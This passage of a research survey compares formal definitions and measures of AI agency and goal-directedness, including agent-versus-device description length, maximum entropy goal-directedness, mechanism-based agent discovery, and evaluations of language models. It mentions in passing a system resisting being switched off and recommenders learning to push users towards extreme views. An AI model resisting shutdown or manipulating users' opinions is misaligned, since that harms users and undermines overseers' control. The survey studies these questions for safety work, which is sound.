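| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | below 0.001 |
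| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 0.999 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | above 0.999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which compensates for the wasted steps.

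In another trajectory, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classed it as a device with a probability of 1.00. Orseau and colleagues think that stating the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" makes it less tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. The experiment is weak evidence for their view, because avoiding walls was not one of the four candidate goals, and the method compared the rule only with the theory that the triangle was looking for a balloon.

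The trajectory with a change of target needed an extra assumption. People often switch goals partway through a task, so Orseau and colleagues used a *switching prior*, which allows the agent to change goals at time t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the agent never changes its goal, allowing for the possibility worsens the score by at most log(t + 1). The agent score was 30.3 with the switching prior and 92.1 without it, compared with a device score of 64.5, where lower is better. The same moves are therefore attributed to an agent if the observer allows for goal changes, and to a device otherwise.

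The random trajectory shows a limitation of comparing only two explanations. Giving each move a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, better than either mixture. The 92 per cent probability of a device is therefore not evidence that the triangle was following a rule.

Some agents might also look random under this method. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes agents that try to explore as many paths as possible. They can perform as well as agents that maximise reward, but their behaviour is much more varied. An observer who considered only the four balloons would probably fail to recognise them as agents.

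Xu and Rivera note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera tried to go further by using trained classifiers instead of exact mixtures, but some of the results were discouraging. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, they changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, yet the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

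### The interpreter argument

The gridworld needed only a short list of goals and a simple set of devices. For a general method, the observer needs a prior over every device that a computer program could implement. The standard choice is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. The observer can weight utility functions in the same way.

The difficulty is that the devices then include agents. As Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, explain, a universal computer can imitate any other machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. A program can therefore begin with an interpreter for agents, meaning a general planner and a model of the environment, and end with a goal. This program is a device, because it maps inputs to outputs, but it does exactly what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter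 takes c bits, then

M_d ≥ 2^−c × M_g, and so P(agent) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal of winning at Go takes 1,000 bits to state, the interpreter takes 500, and a list of the policy network's weights takes 100 million. The agent description of a strong Go player is then 1,000 bits long. The best device description is at most 1,500, because it can contain the goal and the interpreter instead of the weights. The agent description is still shorter, but never by more than 500 bits, however sophisticated the system is. A programming language with a built-in command for planning would reduce that advantage to a few bits, so the result of the comparison would depend more on the language than on the system.

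Conversely, any device can be described as an agent whose goal is "do whatever this program does", which adds only a few bits to the description. The shortest agent description and the shortest device description of a system therefore differ in length by at most a constant.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and some imagined environment. In their example, the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. The paper presents the theorem as a challenge to the approach in *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor also co-wrote. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

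The theorem shows that a suitable goal exists, but not that the goal is short, so it doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues. It does mean that only the prior excludes contrived goals. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot yet identify which attributions of goals and beliefs are better than others. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on computation.

### The speed prior and its correction

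Orseau and colleagues also suggest accounting for limits on computation by weighting devices with a *speed prior*, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002, and *The New AI* explains that it favours the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. In Filan and colleagues' version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^−ℓ / t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does.

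This penalizes the interpreter heavily. A planner that checks every sequence of 20 moves, with four options per move, must check 4²⁰ sequences, which adds about 40 bits. In Go, with roughly 200 options per turn, searching to the end of a 200-move game adds about 1,500 bits. The device description of a strong Go player is then about 3,000 bits long, against 1,000 for the agent description, and the gap grows with the length of the game. The speed prior is computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but Filan and colleagues show that computing their version can take doubly exponential time.

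The repair creates the opposite problem, because the agent description adds no bits for planning. The observer works out the agent's best actions with the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps takes ℓ + log₂ t bits to describe as a device. Describing it as an agent with the contrived goal of doing whatever the program does takes ℓ + k bits, where k is small. If k is 20, any program that runs for more than about a million steps looks like an agent.

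To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting each bit of a goal twice, so that a utility function u of length ℓ(u) has a weight of 2^−2ℓ(u). The contrived goal then counts as 2ℓ + 2k bits, and the device description is shorter unless the program runs for more than 2^(ℓ+2k) steps. No physical computer could run a 1,000-bit program for that many steps.

Doubling seems a reasonable repair, but it is somewhat arbitrary, and Orseau and colleagues offer it only as an example. It penalises ordinary goals as well as contrived ones. The goal of winning at Go now counts as 2,000 bits, which is still less than 3,000, so the strong Go player remains an agent. The thermostat's two descriptions were about the same length, so doubling the length of its agent description makes it a device.

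The correction also depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving each program a weight of 2^−2ℓ / t. That version already doubles the penalty on a device's length, so doubling the penalty on goals as well only makes the two equal again, and programs that run for more than 2^(2k) steps look like agents again. When k is 20, that is about a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can complete in minutes.

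### When a goal saves nothing

On this account, a system is a non-agent if its goal-based description is no shorter than its description as a device. The goal-based description saves log₂(M_g / M_d) bits, and if this number is negative, the system is more likely to be a device. The probability that the system is an agent falls below one in a thousand only when the device description is at least about 10 bits shorter.

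A specification of non-agency in these terms must include both a threshold and an observer. It must state which devices and goals the observer considers, how the observer weights them, and how much computation the observer can use. For an observer with unlimited computing power and a good planner, a goal-based description of a system is rarely much shorter than a device description. People have neither, so the same system can be an agent to them.

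The weather forecaster looks less like an agent here than under Kosoy's score, even if accuracy is on the list of goals. "Return the probability of rain given these measurements" describes a device, and it is about as short as the goal of forecasting accurately. The forecaster is therefore a borderline case, like the thermostat, for an observer who ignores running time. Under the speed prior, the time needed to calculate the probability counts against the device description and the doubled penalty for goals counts against the agent description, so the classification depends partly on how hard the weather is to predict.

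A base model is harder to classify from its outputs, because much of the text it predicts comes from agents. A good base model continues the record of a grandmaster's chess game with strong moves and the record of a beginner's game with weak ones. The goal of winning does not explain both continuations, but an observer who saw only the first might well conclude that the model wants to win, and so classify a predictor as an agent. The observer therefore needs trajectories from many different inputs.

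Another problem, which more data would not fix, is that a system's classification can change even if the system stays the same. If researchers found a short and fast mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, the network would be reclassified as a device, although it would still play the same moves. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use non-agency as a guarantee of safety, because a system that resists being switched off will still resist after somebody finds a short description of how it works.

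## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues compare a goal-based description of a system with the best mechanical one, so their verdict can change when somebody finds a shorter mechanical description. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt instead define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is high if we can predict a system's choices much better by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A better mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would therefore not change the network's MEG.

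### From a causal model to a score

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a block of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right.

To measure the extent to which the mouse pursues cheese, an observer draws a causal model with three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D), and whether it gets the cheese (T). The observer then picks D as the decision and T as the target, and proposes a utility function of T, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

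The next step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A clumsy mouse can want cheese too, so the observer can't assume perfect play. Instead, for every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, the observer finds the policy that reaches it with the highest *entropy*, which means the most randomness. Such a policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its degree of success. For a single decision it has the form

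π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[u | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[u | d′, s]),

where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes the right way. Unlike the ε-greedy policy, this formula makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

Finally, the observer takes whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual policy π, and subtracts the score that uniform guessing would get:

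MEG_u(π) = max over π′ in Π_u of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ].

Here Π_u is the set of highest-entropy policies for the utility function u, Pa_D is the information a decision depends on, and |D| is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions the system makes.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the policy that matches this has β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of that policy's predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats.

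These numbers measure evidence. If the mouse reaches the cheese on eight of ten such runs, that result is about seven times as probable under the hypothesis that it seeks cheese with 80 per cent reliability as under random movement.

### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, does not change MEG. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, but it affects the results of an existing method from which MEG derives. If an observer puts the utilities +1 and −1 directly into that method, its predictions for the perfect mouse have an average log-probability of −0.13. With +2 and −2, the average is −0.018, although the mouse and its goal are the same. MEG avoids this problem because the best-fitting β halves when the utilities double.

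The multiplier can also be negative, so even a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could attach a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance. The unsigned score is probably safer for someone trying to rule out goals, because a system that reliably prevents an outcome is as worrying as one that reliably brings it about.

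MEG is never negative, and a uniformly random policy scores exactly zero. The maximum is the sum of log |D| over all decisions, which a system reaches if its policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one. A thermostat that chooses between on and off can therefore score up to 0.69 per decision, as much as the perfect mouse, and MEG does not penalize its simple mechanism. AlphaGo's policy network chooses among roughly 200 moves, so its maximum is about 5.3 per move. A difference between two systems' raw scores can partly reflect how many options the observer gave each one.

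A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If no target variable lies downstream of a decision in the causal model, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy chooses actions uniformly at random. The stone therefore scores zero, as does a mouse with the goal of reaching cheese in a maze that contains none.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the maximum score in the maze without cheese, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer formalises the situation. The black hole seems less of a problem than they suggest, because if utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy has the same expected utility and the score is again zero.

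### Goals the observer does not know

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For example, a content recommender might be shifting its users' preferences in a direction nobody has guessed. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by taking the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of a chosen set of target variables.

MEG relies on the choice of target variables to avoid contrived goals, whereas Kosoy penalizes complicated goals, as do Orseau and colleagues. If the targets include the system's own outputs, the contrived function u_π is allowed again, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. But if the targets leave out something the system does pursue, MEG can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues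 accept that a low score is a lack of evidence for goals, not evidence that the system has none.

One of their theorems makes the choice easier. Suppose a set of variables S blocks every path in the causal model between the decisions D and some later outcome T, so that D and T are independent once S is known. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

If tomorrow's state of the world screens off everything later, a system must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards that state as towards any outcome next week. The theorem is useful for specifying non-agency because a low score for the intermediate variables guarantees a low score for everything they screen off. To meet the condition, the intermediate variables must also block paths that run through a common cause, such as the air pressure that influences both a forecast and the weather.

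### Computing it

For sequences of decisions, the paper gives algorithms that work when each state of the environment depends only on the previous state and action. If the utility function is known, the algorithm starts with some value of β, computes the matching highest-entropy policy by working backwards from the last step, and compares that policy's expected utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse. This always converges on the β with the highest predictive accuracy, because accuracy has a single peak as β varies.

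If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck before it finds the best goal, so it yields only a lower bound on MEG. A lower bound can show that a system has a goal, but showing that it lacks one would require an upper bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them and a wind that blows it one square upwards 30 per cent of the time. It receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each size, in nats:

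| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A bigger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying, and the score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows. The search's score did not fall in the same way because the search found a narrower goal. The optimal policy for the true reward always heads for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search's score was lower than the true reward's, which shows that the lower bound can be loose.

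Another experiment mixed random actions into a good policy. With 10 per cent random actions, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4, and with 50 per cent it was 0.20. The cliff may explain why a little randomness lowers MEG so much: a competent agent would almost never step towards it, so a few steps that way suggest that the agent hardly cares about the reward. A clumsy agent with a definite goal can therefore look almost goalless. The search found a different utility function that scored 26.1 for the policy with 10 per cent random actions, more than ten times the score of its actual goal.

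*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the general lesson that a high score shows that behaviour fits some objective, but not that the objective is the agent's own. This is a serious problem for inferring a system's goals, but less so for ruling goals out, because a fit with any objective would count against a system that should have no goals.

MEG has two further limits as a safety test. The score depends on the situations the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment. MEG also assumes that the system is the only decision-maker in its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each trying to anticipate the other, and note that the methods available for such cases take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows.

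### A forecaster with the goal of being right

The following derivation is not in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although it starts from the mouse. Rename the cheese's position "tomorrow's weather", the mouse's move "the forecast", and getting the cheese "being correct". Rain and sun are equally likely, and the forecast is one or the other. None of the arithmetic changes, so a forecaster that is right 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19 towards the goal of being correct. For one that is right 90 per cent of the time, the score is

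0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 = 0.37.

A forecaster with accuracy p scores ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero only at p = ½. Requiring zero MEG for every goal would therefore allow only forecasts no better than a coin toss. Relaxing the limit to 0.01 nats would permit an accuracy of only about 57 per cent.

More realistic models make this worse. A real forecaster sees only today's measurements. Suppose the measurements point to the right answer 80 per cent of the time and the forecaster always follows them. Once the causal model includes the measurements, its MEG rises to 0.69, because it always makes the best choice given what it sees, even though it is still wrong one day in five. Now suppose it announces a probability of rain in whole percentages, under a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for stating the Bayesian posterior. It has 101 options and always picks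 the best one, so its MEG is ln 101, or about 4.6. A program that only computes posteriors therefore gets the maximum possible MEG for the goal of accuracy.

As under Kosoy's definition, the forecaster scores zero for goals about the weather itself, which its forecasts don't affect. Forecasts can affect other things, so suppose people buy umbrellas whenever the forecast is rain, and take umbrella sales as the goal. Sales depend only on the forecast, so the highest-entropy policies for this goal predict rain with the same probability every day, whatever the weather. The forecaster with 80 per cent accuracy predicts rain on half of all days, so none of these policies predicts its forecasts better than a coin toss. Its MEG towards umbrella sales is therefore zero, while a system that always predicted rain would score 0.69.

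A specification based on MEG therefore needs the same list of forbidden goals as one based on Kosoy's score. The list must include goals about the effects of the predictions but leave out the goal of predicting correctly. MEG does not supply this list, and even a good list still produces false alarms. For example, in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a perfect forecaster predicts sun on 99 per cent of days. The hypothesis that the forecaster aims to keep umbrella sales low predicts its forecasts much better than a coin toss does, so its MEG towards umbrella sales is 0.64, even though it does not take umbrella sales into account.

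Comparing the forecasts with the usual frequency of rain instead of a coin toss would avoid this particular false alarm. A more general remedy is to check whether the forecasts would change if they stopped affecting umbrella sales. *Discovering Agents*, an earlier paper, uses a similar test to identify agents.

### Measuring language models

Computing MEG for a language model in a realistic setting is probably intractable, so researchers have turned to cruder measures. In October 2024, Xu and Rivera presented classifiers that distinguish models by the kind of feedback they received in training. They tested a classifier on a model that had received feedback on ten tokens (word fragments) per text, an amount the classifier had not been trained on. It placed that model between those with feedback on one token and those with feedback on all of them, which suggests that it detects a real property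 of the training. Its accuracy was above 70 per cent for models that received full feedback.

In a similar experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is compatible with Xu and Rivera's because their classifiers used, instead of weights, a network's activations while it processed text.

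Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that most measures, including MEG, confuse wanting to achieve something with being able to. A poor chess player may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities towards a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

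where R is the system's average performance on a task, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R_c is the best performance possible with the system's capabilities. With invented numbers, if random choices build a tower of 15 cm, full use of a model's abilities would build one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, its GD is 0.67.

R_c is hard to estimate, so Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break into smaller ones. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an instrument whose typical error was 10 per cent. They separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 attempts to see how tall the towers would be if it always measured that carefully. In the other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two equally tall towers, sometimes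 with random disturbances.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance only somewhat.

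The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that GD measures a stable trait. Longer conversations do not seem to explain the shortfall either, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation. But the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead. A GD of zero would show that a model isn't trying to do what it was told, but the model could still have other goals.

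Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add evidence from inside the model. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. It also had trouble ignoring objects that only resembled goals. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

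Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations, to test whether the model's mistakes came from weak pursuit of the goal or from an inaccurate internal map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid. They conclude that many failures reflect an imprecise map rather than a missing goal.

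This is plausible for open grids but less so for mazes, where the figure was 37.4 per cent. Guessing the best of four moves at random would match about a quarter of the mistakes. Altering the activations at single layers did not reliably change the model's moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

These studies measure the pursuit of goals that people assigned. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines preferences that language models already appear to have, and reports a consistent gap between those preferences and what the models do. The gap appeared in a range of recent models, but the study left out the latest frontier models because of cost. Preference-seeking could also still emerge in settings the study did not test.

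*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a graded test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who derived their criteria from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. One of its scales rates purpose from level 0, where a system is purely reactive and has no representation of a goal, to level 4, where it sustains self-directed agency across contexts. Level 0 comes close to defining a non-agent, but a system can meet one of its two conditions without the other. For example, AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive but may still represent winning.

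## Adaptation to changed consequences, and dependence on the frame of description

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way, and bases this definition on experiments that alter those effects. For example, a forecaster that aims to keep umbrella sales low should forecast differently once its forecasts stop affecting sales, provided it has a chance to adjust.

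Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets a price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably choose a different price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could misclassify the rock as an agent, because the method uses only what a system does, not what it would have done under different conditions. They add that the method works poorly for a system that makes a single two-way choice, since no goal is shorter to state than such a simple policy.

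The definition has had some influence. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, takes its notion of "functional agency" from it.

### Mechanism variables

To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable X in a causal model with a *mechanism variable*, written X̃, which determines how X depends on its causes. In a model of the firm, the price is an ordinary variable and the firm's pricing rule is its mechanism. The number of sales is another ordinary variable, and its mechanism includes the customers' sensitivity to price.

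Most mechanisms do not respond to one another. Altitude affects air temperature through the same physical law in every country, and much research on causal models assumes that all mechanisms are independent in this way. Agents are an exception. The firm's pricing rule, for example, depends on how customers respond to prices. Kenton and colleagues therefore look for agents by checking which mechanisms respond to other mechanisms.

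Their experiments have to give the system a chance to adapt. Picking up a mouse and putting it down on the left intervenes on an ordinary variable and affects one run of the experiment. Making the floor slippery for every run intervenes on a mechanism. The experimenters then wait until the mouse's behaviour settles before recording its new policy.

### The mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen square with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

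If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right. Now suppose the experimenters change the floor so that the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability only 0.25. Going right then gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and going left gives 0.70. Once the mouse has learned this, it goes left, so the mechanism of D has responded to the mechanism of X. With the original floor, moving the cheese to the left in 90 per cent of runs would also make the mouse switch.

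These experiments show that the mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but they don't show which one it cares about for its own sake. To find out, the experimenters can deliver cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so where it ended up mattered only as a means of getting cheese. They can also carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. It then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, which confirms that it had been responding because its choice affected the outcome.

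Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism, W̃, to another, D̃, *terminal* if D̃ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything further along, but stops responding when D no longer affects anything. For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism is terminal and the arrow from the ice's mechanism is not. A stone in the mouse's place would respond to nothing, so its mechanism would have no incoming arrows.

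### The algorithm and the theorem

The procedure for finding agents uses two algorithms. The first takes each pair of variables, including mechanisms, changes one while holding every variable outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow if the other responds. It then uses the cutting experiments to mark the terminal arrows. The second algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents.

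Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies all the agents, decisions and utilities correctly under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents, in which decisions affect utilities.
2. Every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms.
3. An agent with several equally good policies chooses between them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
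4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. The experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem shows that, if adaptation is the mark of agency, experiments are enough to detect agency. It can't show that adaptation is what makes something an agent, because the fourth assumption is close to the definition. The second assumption is very demanding, since no animal or AI system responds optimally to every change. Weaker conditions are enough to detect a decision, mainly that the experimenters can make some change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to it. Under these weaker conditions, though, the procedure may also report decisions that don't exist.

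Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the first assumption fails. In one, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer, and both have the same utility. The procedure wrongly attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

In the other failure, the procedure misses an agent, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to show that a system has no goals. This happens when an agent's policy affects its utility but its individual decisions do not. For instance, a teacher may gain nothing from any particular detention, but her pupils behave better because they know she gives detentions. Cutting off the effects of a single detention would not reveal why she gave it. A predictor could have a similar influence if people responded to its known pattern of predictions instead of to any particular one.

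### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat rewired to control a cooler still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Because its policy does not change when the effect of its switch changes, Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat on the wall as an agent.

However, if the designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a thermostat that turns on when the room is warm. An observer who counts the design process as part of the system will therefore find that the policy does respond to the change. For that observer, the switch is a decision with the room temperature as its utility, and the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. A thermostat that could discover that the switch now cooled the room, and reverse its rule, would be an agent even if the observer left out the design process.

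Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. AlphaGo's policy network is therefore not an agent by itself, although the network and its training together are. This may seem odd, since a mouse is an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues accept that including the creation process may be inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

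In the other test cases, the result depends on how the system receives information about a change. If stalemate started to count as a win, a chess engine that took the rules as an input would play differently, but an engine with the old rules built into its code would not. A language model's weights are fixed after training, but it may choose differently if a user tells it in a prompt that its actions now have different effects. Frozen weights are therefore not enough to show that a language model is a non-agent, even if its training is left out of the description.

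Leaving out the training process can also hide a system's influence on people. Recommender systems can learn to push users towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to prevent this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for real clicks. Its proposers concluded that the recommender would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

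But developers usually fit a model of this kind to past clicks. If recommendations started to shift people's opinions in a different way, the click data would change, then the user model, and then the recommender trained on that model. The recommender's policy therefore responds to how its recommendations influence people, and a causal model without mechanism variables does not show this. The proposers probably had a different procedure for building the user model in mind, so their conclusion could still hold. But the same diagram fits both procedures, so it cannot establish that the design is safe.

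### Four properties and four choices

The thermostat's classification depends on where an observer draws its boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every attribution of agency depends on choices like this. They divide a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. An observer has to make a choice before checking each property, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

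For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on the activity, it may make sense to count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Some important quantities, such as the program's optimal policy, depend on which boundary the observer picks.

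A bird flapping its wings differs from a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball because the bird is the source of its action. To make this distinction, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' method, whose results depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is its utility.

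A system's goals depend on the frame of description because every system's behavior fits some contrived goal. An observer therefore needs a principle for excluding contrived goals, such as Dennett's requirement that a goal should help predict the system's behavior.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but its rule never changes. Kenton and colleagues require the rule to change, so a thermostat fails their test even though it turns on and off in response to temperature.

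Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. The argument shows that an observer has to make choices, but not that every system is an agent in some frames and not in others. On the source of action, for example, they claim only that the result sometimes changes with the choice of variables. Agency also requires all four properties at once, so a system that lacks one of them in every frame is not an agent in any frame, however much the other three vary.

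### Whether agency is relative or subjective

Velocity also depends on a frame, but it is still objective. A passenger seated on a train is at rest relative to the train and may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. The passenger has a single measurable velocity in each frame, and adding the train's velocity relative to the track converts the first into the second.

Agency, like velocity, depends on the frame of description, but an observer who has fixed the frame can't also choose the answer. The three models of the thermometer do not contradict one another, and anyone who repeated the experiments with the same variables should find the same decisions and utilities. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define agency differently, but their answer is also fixed once the frame is chosen. Given a physical system and a proposed decision problem,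 one can in principle check whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about that problem and whether it acts optimally on them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agency relative to five stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and over what period to measure its effects. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", and compares systems only when these choices match.

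Converting an answer about agency from one frame to another is harder. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows how to do it in some cases. Its example is actor-critic, a reinforcement learning design that Kenton and colleagues had also analysed. The critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed frame there are two agents, a critic that aims at accurate predictions and an actor that aims at high predictions, and neither aims at the reward itself. In a coarser frame that leaves out the critic, a single agent maximises reward.

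Kenton and colleagues suggested that both descriptions were accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the coarser description is a valid simplification of the finer one, meaning that corresponding interventions on the mechanisms give matching results in both.

Not every pair of frames has such a conversion. McGregor and colleagues note that very different kinds of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour, apparently with no simple rule for converting one set into another.

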